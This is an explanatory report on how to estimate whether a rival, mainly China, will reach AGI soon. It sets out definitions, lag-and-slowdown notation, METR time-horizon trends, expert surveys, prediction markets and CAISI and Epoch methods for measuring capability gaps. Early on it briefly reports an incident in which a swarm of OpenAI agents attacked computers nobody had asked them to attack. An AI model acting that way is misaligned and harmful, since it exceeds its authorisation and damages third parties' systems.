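# How likely is a rival to reach artificial general intelligence soon, and how should the estimate be made?

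## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build one, and many people in both countries describe the effort as a race. Arguments about how fast AI development should go often rely on the claim that a rival is close to AGI, so anyone who slows down will lose. This claim combines several predictions, and a person can, without contradiction, think one of them nearly certain and another very unlikely.

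Even some people who want to slow down rely on a version of it. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that developers must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. One reason is that AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement, which he thinks has sped up progress drastically since about the summer of 2026. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, then agreeing limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

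But the lead that American companies hold over authoritarian states, chiefly China, limits how far democracies can slow down. Amodei writes that if they slow by more than that lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party), a passage that Qian, a research scholar at the research organisation GovAI, takes as a starting point. Because of this limit, Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China".

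Others use the same premise to argue for full speed. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown, arguing that the United States is ahead of China and must stay there because "whoever wins AI wins". Chhabra (2025), testifying to a US Senate committee, faulted the Biden administration for doing too little to "maintain and extend America's lead in AI", and used the point to argue about access to chips. *Regulate or Compete?* traces this kind of argument to American debates that predate the current models, on privacy rules and on breaking up the large technology companies, in which opponents of regulation cited the fear of losing ground to China.

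Trump and Amodei agree that America leads and that the lead matters, but they disagree about whether any of it can be given up. That disagreement is partly about how large a lead is enough, and hardly anyone gives a figure. When Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead how far ahead would be far enough, no one had a clear answer. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei a prior question: a lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?

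### Rival, AGI, soon, reach

For Washington, the rival is China. The usual reason, given by a speaker in a Carnegie Endowment discussion, is that no other country has the military, economic, diplomatic and technological means to displace the United States as the world's most influential power. Amodei's reason is narrower. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'*, he considers China second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, and he fears what the Chinese government would do with the technology at home.

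Beijing sees the United States as the rival. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that China's minister of state security named Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of systems that make it easier to find security holes and turn them into weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the state newspaper China Daily, which described Amodei's call to slow AI development as an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance".

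An AI laboratory's rival is often another company in the same country. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, calls OpenAI Anthropic's main rival at the frontier and thinks other companies will struggle to catch either of them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies competing for customers and investment, with Anthropic currently winning and preparing to go public. He raises this because he doubts that Amodei should set the pace of development. His worry about motive is fair, since a leading company has commercial reasons to favor a limit on that pace, but it has no bearing on the size of the lead over China.

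A country also differs from a company as a rival, because it has AGI as soon as any one of its developers does. China has several serious developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, so its chance of reaching AGI is at least as high as its best company's. A bad year at DeepSeek lowers that chance only a little if Moonshot is doing well. Anthropic has more rivals than the US government does, because its rivals include other American developers as well as all the Chinese ones.

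People judge who is ahead by comparing models, which are trained AI systems such as Claude or GPT. A developer releases a model when it lets outsiders use it, which may be well after the model was working internally. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers set by training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the model. These are called open-weight models. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a way of scoring the answers, that people use to test many models. The frontier is the best capability that any developer has reached at a given date.

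A country's place in AI rankings can change within months as companies release new models. ABC News reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third in the world shortly after its release in July 2026, according to the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it ranked ninth. It could have fallen without getting any worse, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models.

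Defining AGI as a system that can do "nearly all the intellectual work people do" leaves open how well it must do that work and which people it must match. Some stricter definitions require a high degree of autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (coping with a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (doing them well), all at or above the level of the most capable humans. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which *The Adolescence of Technology* defines as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch, and equipped with every interface available to a remote worker.

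Forecasters give such different dates for AGI partly because they define it differently. A developer's models might improve steadily, first doing the work of an ordinary office professional with someone checking on them every hour, then working for weeks without supervision, and later proving theorems that had defeated specialists. A definition that requires only competent work across the board would date AGI to the first stage. One that also requires autonomy would date it to the second, and Amodei's definition would date it to the third at the earliest.

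The definitions do not always fall in order from easy to hard. Amodei sets a very high standard in *most* relevant fields, while the looser definition sets a lower standard in *nearly all* of them. A system could be superb at mathematics and programming but do the ordinary work of a manager or a teacher badly, in which case it might come close to meeting Amodei's definition and still fail the looser one.

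The choice of definition can also change the gap between two developers. A rival may be close behind on exam questions but far behind on long unsupervised projects. An estimate must therefore use one definition throughout, because comparing the leader's date under one definition with the rival's date under another does not measure the gap between them.

"Soon" is easier to define, since it only needs a date. Anthropic's policy paper on AI leadership, for example, is built around 2028. Events can prove a forecast of "by the end of 2028" wrong, but "soon" can go unrefuted for decades. The right date depends on the decision that the estimate is meant to inform. Amodei hopes that a slowdown might give an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, so his proposal depends on what a rival could do in roughly that period. Qian considers the same period in response to the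 fear that Chinese researchers will leave American laboratories and go home, and argues that their leaving would not change progress at the frontier in that time. Somebody planning chip factories needs a later date. A later deadline can only raise the probability of meeting it, so two people who disagree about whether a rival will reach AGI "soon" may just have different years in mind.

"Reach" has at least four meanings. The rival might build AGI first. It might build AGI on its own, but some months after the leader. It might copy or steal the leader's system. Or it might run AGI at scale, with enough copies to change its economy or its army.

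Copying and theft are a large part of the American worry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists stronger protection against model theft among Amodei's conditions, along with measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Theft could bring a rival level with the leader almost overnight, but it would not supply the people and computing power needed to build the next model. Nobody can copy a system that does not exist yet, so a rival would have to do some further work of its own to get ahead.

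Whether a rival can run AGI at scale is a stricter test than whether it has AGI. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei described what all the companies are trying to build as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which IBTimes UK explains as the combined intellectual capability of tens of millions of highly skilled people. A state with a single stolen AGI model and few chips would have AGI, but it could not run nearly enough copies to match that capability.

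None of the four meanings covers popularity. Tom's Hardware notes that many users have moved to cheaper models, some of them Chinese. Qian complains that American debate lumps this kind of success together with frontier capability, as if winning customers were evidence of being near AGI. It is at best weak evidence, because people buy cheap models for their low price.

### Three questions, and some notation

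Once AGI and the other terms are defined, the claim raises three questions: when today's leader will reach AGI (T), how much later the rival will reach it (L), and how to combine the two estimates. The rival's date is T + L, where L is negative if the rival gets there first. Nobody knows T or L, so an estimate should give each a range of values with probabilities attached, then combine the two ranges.

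- The date question: will the rival have AGI by a given date D? It will if T + L is no later than D.
- The order question: will the rival have AGI before the leader? It will if L is less than zero.
- The slowdown question: would the rival pass the leader if the leader slowed down? If the leader delays its own arrival by a time s, and the rival carries on as before, the rival passes when L is less than s.

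The three questions can have very different answers because the date question depends on T + L, the order question depends only on whether L is negative, and the slowdown question depends on how L compares with a delay that the leader chooses.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a rival is certain to reach AGI exactly three months after the leader. The rival will then have AGI by any date at least three months after the leader gets there. It has no chance of being first, but it would overtake a leader that paused work for four months. Calling this rival "close" is accurate, but it doesn't tell the listener which of these three things is meant.

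People who make the claim tend to switch between the questions. "Whoever wins AI wins" is about order, as is Anthropic's argument that much depends on where the most capable systems are built first. Amodei's fear that an autocracy would use AI to read its citizens' messages and crush dissent is about the date, because a government that gets AGI second can still do that. An expert's remark to ABC News that the gap between American and Chinese models is "narrow and fragile" bears most directly on the slowdown question, because a narrow gap leaves little room to slow down but does not by itself make it likely that the follower will arrive first.

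The answers also depend on who is asking. If America leads China, the answer to "will the rival have it first?" is probably no in Washington and probably yes in Beijing, on the same evidence. Anthropic has to ask the slowdown question about OpenAI as well as China, and the lag that matters to it is that of its closest rival. This may explain why, in Amodei's plan, Anthropic commits to letting in outside evaluators on its own but wants other companies to join it in limiting the rate of progress. Amodei stresses that coordination would spare developers from giving up commercial advantage.

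The slowdown question hides an assumption. The rule that the rival passes when L is less than s holds only if the rival keeps its old speed while the leader slows, and Amodei's bracketed word "unpaced" assumes just that. A rival that learns from the leader's releases, or trains on the leader's outputs, will have less to learn from during the delay. Part of the delay then passes on to the rival. Call that part k, as a share of s. The leader arrives at T + s and the rival at T + L + ks, so the rival passes only if

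L < (1 − k)s

When k is zero, this is Amodei's rule. When k is one, the rival never overtakes the leader, however long the leader waits, because the whole delay passes on to it. In the invented example, the rival is three months behind and the leader delays by four months. If the delay doesn't slow the rival at all, the rival arrives a month before the leader. If half of the delay passes on to the rival, it arrives a month after the leader.

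People disagree about how large k would be. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the worry is that China would "push the frontier a lot" after catching up. This implies that k is high, or at least that a country that is good at following may not be good at leading. But ABC News reports that China's top leaders want to accelerate development and rely on their own technology. If they saw an American slowdown as an opening, they might spend more, and k could even fall below zero.

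Under an agreement, the two sides would negotiate k. If both delay by the same amount, k equals one and their order doesn't change. In 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*, Amodei says a pause would need a verifiable agreement among all the relevant players, including geopolitical adversaries. In a second essay, dated November 2026, he still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first. thezvi takes this to mean a pause by the American side alone. According to thezvi, Amodei nonetheless thinks the lead is big enough for reasonable precautions, so in the notation he rejects a large s but accepts a small one.

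The inequality also partly answers Qian's question of how much lead is enough. Qian found that the implicit policy in Washington was "the larger, the better". The lead needed depends on s, the length of the slowdown it is meant to allow, plus some margin because nobody knows L or k exactly. Critics therefore need to say how long the slowdown should last before they can say that the lead is too short for it.

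## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, worldwide and by country

Most published AGI forecasts are for T, the date when the first developer anywhere builds it. Very few are for a specific country. A worldwide forecast still helps in judging a rival, because it sets an upper limit on the rival's chances. If forecasters give AGI a 50% chance of existing by the end of 2030, anyone who accepts that forecast can give China, or any other single country, at most a 50% chance of having it by then.

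Forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive by extending a measured trend, building a model on that trend, or collecting many people's opinions. The heads of AI companies also announce their own dates. The forecasts range from 2026 into the next century.

### Extending the trend in task length

The trend comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated rate of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50%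 horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes a skilled person two hours, which the model usually finishes several times faster.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It also found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives four months as the possible faster doubling time. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though in March it corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements.

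In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 110 minutes to 16 hours takes about 3.1 doublings, and METR posted the two results about 13 months apart. That fits the four-month rate, though METR changed the task set in between.

To extend the trend, pick a target and count doublings. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so starting from 16 hours:

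log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

If the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time doubles every four months, it would reach one month in about 13.5 months, by late June 2027. If it doubles every seven months, that would take almost 24 months, until the end of April 2028.

The forecast's starting point is uncertain because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks in its original set ran from one second to 16 hours, and a model that succeeds on most of the longest ones has so few failures that a handful of tasks determine the estimate of its 50% point. But an error in the starting point has a limited effect on the forecast. If the true horizon in May was 32 hours, the forecast date for a one-month horizon would be one doubling earlier, or four to seven months.

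The required success rate affects the date more. At 80% success, the same Mythos model had a horizon of only 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching 167 hours from there takes about 5.8 doublings, which moves the date to April 2028 at the fast rate and September 2029 at the slow one. Someone delegating a month of work might reasonably want a success rate above 80%.

None of these dates is a date for AGI. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score them. Most jobs are messier and involve other people. METR also bases its two-hour tasks on what a new hire could do in two hours, rather than an experienced employee who already knows the project. In other domains METR found similar exponential growth from different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some kind of office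 work were a hundred times shorter than for software and doubled at the same rate, it would be 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at the fast rate and almost four at the slow one.

Even within software, the horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, AI systems would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on large programming jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas, while the 90% horizon would be more like hours or days. Both numbers could be right, so someone could quote the first to argue that AGI is near or the second to argue that it is far.

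### A model built on the trend

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses METR's measurements to forecast when AI will reach a milestone it calls the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

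The forecasters use the time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it) an automated coder would need. They then project when the leading company will have that much, allowing for AI that speeds up AI research. Over the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In a later update, AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again, and that its forecasters felt somewhat more confident because they had improved the model and the evidence behind it.

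A median that moves by more than a year in one quarter is not very stable. The forecasters also have to judge how long a time horizon an automated coder needs, which no experiment can settle in advance. The horizons they care about now lie in the range METR calls unreliable, so they have had to look for other evidence as the milestone gets close.

An automated coder would also fall well short of AGI. A company could stop needing programmers and still need people to run experiments, negotiate contracts or decide what to build. The AI Futures Project's mid-2028 date is for an automated coder, not AGI. The time between the two could be short or long, depending on how much automated programming speeds up everything else.

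### Surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

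The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People tend to quote the 2050 figure without its condition, which makes AGI sound nearer than the panel thinks it is. A 50% chance by 2050, given an 80% chance of the event, is a 40% chance overall. Likewise the overall chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The date at which the overall chance reaches 50% lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065, at around 2057 if the probability rises evenly. (This is approximate, since the two medians need not come from the same expert.)

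Panelists had to predict what a majority of panelists would agree on, and that agreement could come later than the system itself. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises this wording. One defence raised there is that people may answer more honestly when asked about other people's opinions.

The definition of AGI is a less convincing explanation for the experts' late forecasts because they also gave late dates on a much plainer question. The institute asked when a model would reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. When the survey opened, the best measured horizon at that success rate was 1.5 hours, 2.4 doublings short of eight. Even at seven months per doubling, a model would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. So the median expert must have expected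 the trend to slow sharply or had not done this calculation. While the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success for Mythos, already within the 3 to 4 hours that the groups had predicted for the end of the year.

Researchers who publish on AI have been answering similar questions for a decade. AI Impacts, a group that surveys them, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming science continues without disruption. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

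AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labor", which means that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than people. The respondents put the 50% date for that at 2116, 69 years after their date for machines that beat people at every task. The gap is very strange because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. At least one of these dates cannot reflect a settled view of the future, which is a reason to be wary of relying on either to within a decade.

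### Forecasting platforms and markets

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, combines probability distributions that anybody can enter and later change. Its question on the "first general AI system" has exact criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* reproduces for its own prediction market. A single system must reliably pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges trying to expose it can send text, images and audio. It must also do well on written exams and programming problems, and be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

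Around 26 October 2026, the 1,900 or so forecasters on Metaculus had a median of 8 November 2030 for this system. The middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The forecast has moved around a lot:

| Date of reading | Median for the first general AI system |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | November 2030 |

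The February 2025 reading comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) and the June 2026 reading from Metaculus. The median forecast date became later by more than three years in the eight months after February 2025, then earlier by more than two years between June and October 2026. Because the median shifts this much, a Metaculus forecast is of little use to a reader without the month it was taken.

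The site has a similar question with an easier target. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020) requires a system that passes a text conversation test and a few set exams and can learn an old video game. In October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027. A quarter of the probability lay before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some forecasters may think that an existing system qualifies, and others may have forgotten to update their forecasts.

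Several betting markets cover AGI, but they add limited evidence about when it will arrive. The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest, gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year. But a company can announce AGI before or after achieving it, or never announce it. On Manifold, which uses play money, the median arrival date was 2036. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question also shows 2036, but that date is an average, which a few traders who think AGI might take until 2100 can pull years past the median.

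### Statements by laboratories

Company heads rarely publish a method for their forecasts, so readers can't check the reasoning. The RAND Forecasting Initiative collected several of their statements in 2025 as background to a forecasting question about whether any government would announce AGI. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI", but gave no date. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that advanced AI could arrive as early as 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI between 2030 and 2035. The Information reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects AI that can learn as well as a person in 5 to 20 years.

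These people see unreleased models, so they have better information than most forecasters, but they also raise money based on the technology's promise. Their statements are also hard to prove wrong. "As early as 2026" would still be true if AGI arrived in 2040, because the phrase means only that 2026 was possible.

Definitions of AGI also differ. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a scale with several levels of AGI, one of which requires only matching an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. In 2024 an OpenAI employee claimed that the company had already achieved AGI, by which he meant a system better than most humans at most tasks.

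### How much of the spread comes from definitions

| Source | What the forecast is about | Date asked | Median or stated date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR trend, extended | One-month software tasks, 50% success | May 2026 | June 2027 (4-month doubling) or April 2028 (7-month) | Trend continues |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | Automated coder | Early 2026 | Mid-2028 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in all non-physical occupations | April–May 2026 | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |
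| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | As above | April–May 2026 | 2047 | As above |
| AI Impacts | Every task, better and cheaper than people | 2023 | 2047 | Science undisrupted |
| AI Impacts | Every occupation automatable | 2023 | 2116 | Science undisrupted |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" system | October 2026 | September 2027 | None |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system", including robotics | October 2026 | November 2030 | None |
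| Hassabis, via RAND Forecasting Initiative | AGI, no fixed test | 2025 | 2030–2035 (a range) | None |

Metaculus gives the cleanest measure of how much the definition of AGI affects forecasts, because much the same crowd forecast under two definitions on the same day. The median date was 38 months later under the stricter definition. Changes of mind matter about as much, since the median for the stricter definition also moved by 38 months between February and October 2025, with no change in the wording.

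The twenty-year gap between Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is harder to explain by differences in the questions. Removing the institute's condition widens the gap to about 27 years. The institute's definition is stricter about occupations and cost, but only Metaculus requires a robot that can build a model car. The institute's experts also forecast much slower progress than the trend on METR's eight-hour tasks, where everyone uses the same definition. Some of the gap must therefore be a real disagreement about how fast AI is improving. That disagreement probably accounts for several years, but nobody can give a figure because nobody has asked both groups the same AGI question.

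ThinkTankWeekly's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a summary of a review by the research organisation RAND, reports that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier, with many now in the 2030s. These approaches are less independent than the summary claims, because the AI Futures Project builds on METR's data and Metaculus forecasters can consult both. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, the same error may appear in all three. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion and that none of the forecasts is reliable enough to rule it in or out.

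### Which country gets there first

Forecasts by country are scarce, and those for China mostly concern companies. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) gave Alphabet (Google's parent company) 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%, with 61 people forecasting. A later reading with 78 forecasters, shown beside Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, had Alphabet at 33.1%, Anthropic at 26.4% and OpenAI at 21.6%. These three American companies total 81%, and the remaining 19% covers every Chinese developer as well as Meta, xAI and any developer that has not started yet. The forecast chance that a Chinese company is first is therefore below 19%, compared with an upper limit of 26% in the earlier reading.

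Only a small number of people have answered this question, and it stays open until 2076 unless someone builds AGI sooner, so they have little reason to update their forecasts. Still, it is one of the few direct forecasts of who will be first. Metaculus forecasters also give an 87% chance that the first AGI will come from a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance that it will come from a government project, which suggests that a secret state programme in any country is unlikely to be first.

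The most specific Chinese estimate comes from Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that he saw a less than 20% chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones through a fundamental breakthrough in the next three to five years. This doesn't amount to agreement with the 19% from Metaculus, because Lin was talking about overtaking on AI in general within a fixed period, while the Metaculus forecast is about AGI, whenever it arrives. His estimate is useful because he knew the work of a leading Chinese laboratory and had no obvious reason to understate its prospects to customers, although a Chinese executive asking for more chips might have one.

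Lin and the Metaculus forecasters were judging who will be ahead, not how soon China will have AGI. There appears to be no public forecast for China that gives both a median year and a definition of AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study of American and Chinese competition by the Washington research institute CNAS, takes no position on whether or when AGI will emerge and assumes for the sake of argument that it is imminent or already here. It also notes that AGI is not yet the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, which makes it less surprising that fewer dated forecasts come from China.

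Survey evidence suggests that forecasters' backgrounds affect the dates they give. Grace and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked 352 researchers when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Those from Asia gave a median of 30 years and those from North America 74. The survey grouped researchers by where they had been undergraduates, so someone educated in Beijing and working in California counted as Asian. The answers were forecasts for the whole world, so they are not evidence that Asian countries would get there sooner. The survey is nearly a decade old, but a 44-year gap among people in the same profession is a good reason to ask who is on a panel before using its median.

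The rules of some forecasting questions limit what they show about which country will reach AGI first. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first?* showed 60%, but the market resolves "yes" if either country makes an announcement by the end of 2030, so the 60% doesn't measure which of them will be first. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question depended on whether a government official would declare that AGI had been achieved in that official's own country, so a false declaration would have counted but a secret system would not. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese laboratory will take first place on a major leaderboard, which could happen for a few weeks without AGI being near.

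The Council on Foreign Relations asked a broader question about how many actors would be able to develop frontier models in 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses collected between April and June 2026. Of these, 46% expected two or three actors to have this ability, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Only 10% placed themselves near the middle. Answers differed widely by age, with 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, against 32% of those 65 and over. Because 84% of respondents were based in North America, the results largely reflect American views of other countries. Many smaller countries could build models near the frontier by 2035 if the majority is right, but almost none could if the minority is right.

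Europe's best-known official forecast came from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. She told a budget conference in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She was talking about AI worldwide and did not claim that a European company would do it. In its action plan for AI, the Commission similarly expects a possible leap towards AGI from the next generation of frontier models, but does not say who will build them.

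There appear to be no serious forecasts of when AGI will be built in Europe, the Gulf states, Russia, Japan or South Korea. The Metaculus question about who will be first counts their developers and China's together in a single 19%. Each one's chance of being first is therefore at most 19%, and most forecasters would probably put it much lower. The question doesn't cover how soon any of them might follow.

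## Measuring in months how far one developer is behind another

Hardly anyone publishes a dated AGI forecast for China, so analysts usually take a forecast for the leader and add the rival's current lag. A lag is the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and another reaching it. To measure it, analysts have to convert test scores, which are percentages, into months.

Percentages alone are a poor measure of how far one developer is behind another. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government unit that tests American and Chinese models, reported its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model in software engineering and cybersecurity. That December, CAISI (2025) compared Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 led by more than 33 percentage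 points on one cybersecurity benchmark and by half a point on a test of general knowledge, but was slightly behind on a set of competition mathematics problems. Depending on the test, these results could suggest that Moonshot was far behind, level or ahead.

### How item response theory scores a model

CAISI has since adopted a method based on item response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from a table of results. The theory comes from exams for people. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance p that the model solves the task is

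p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), work out as e^(θ − δ). If two models A and B attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the comparison:

odds for A / odds for B = e^(θ_A − θ_B)

So a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task, easy or hard.

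CAISI can't observe θ or δ directly, so it estimates them from a table of each model's result on each task, choosing the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. The models don't all need to take the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap.

Suppose an old model solves half the tasks on an easy test, a new model solves half the tasks on a hard one, and nobody has run either model on the other's test. A third model, run on both, solves 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. Its odds of success are 4 on the easy test and 1/4 on the hard one, so moving from the easy test to the hard one divides the odds by 16. The old model's odds are 1 on the easy test, so they would be 1/16 on the hard test, where the new model's odds are 1. The new model therefore has 16 times the old model's odds on any task.

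The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, worked through

CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in an evaluation published in May. Before seeing the results, it committed to nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The five fields count equally in the fit, so three mathematics tests together carry no more weight than cybersecurity. V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260.

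The difference is 460 points. Since 400 points mean ten times the odds, 460 points mean 10^(460/400), or about 14 times. The effect on V4's chance of success depends on how hard the task is:

| GPT-5.5's chance of solving a task | V4's chance of solving the same task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.8% |

This is why the two models score about the same on easy tests. On the three mathematics benchmarks, GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100% and V4 scored 96% or 97%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%.

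Even the PortBench scores differ by a factor of only 4.5 in odds, well short of 14. This is partly because a benchmark mixes tasks of many difficulties, and the tasks that both models can do, or that neither can, pull their average scores together. Fitting a statistical model to results on individual tasks avoids this problem and can show a larger difference than the averages suggest.

To convert points into months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. It then uses least squares to fit a straight line to each country's frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model from that country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, which is how many months after the American line the Chinese line reaches the same score.

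By this method CAISI found a lag of about eight months. Comparing individual models gives the same answer, since V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, eight months earlier. (On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported itself, V4 looked only about two months behind.)

The best American score had risen by roughly 460 points in those eight months, or 57 points a month. CAISI gives V4's score a margin of error of 28 points either way, which is about two weeks of progress at that rate. The statistical error in the score therefore matters far less than the choice of tests.

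In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese model, released in June, was about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. That is two months shorter than the lag measured for V4, but the difference is weak evidence that the gap had shrunk, because each figure depends on a single release and CAISI had changed its set of benchmarks slightly in between.

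### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most widely quoted lags come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model. The paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which is close to item response theory.

The main difference from CAISI's version is that each benchmark has a slope as well as a difficulty. Epoch AI writes the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D and slope α as

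expected score = σ(α[C − D])

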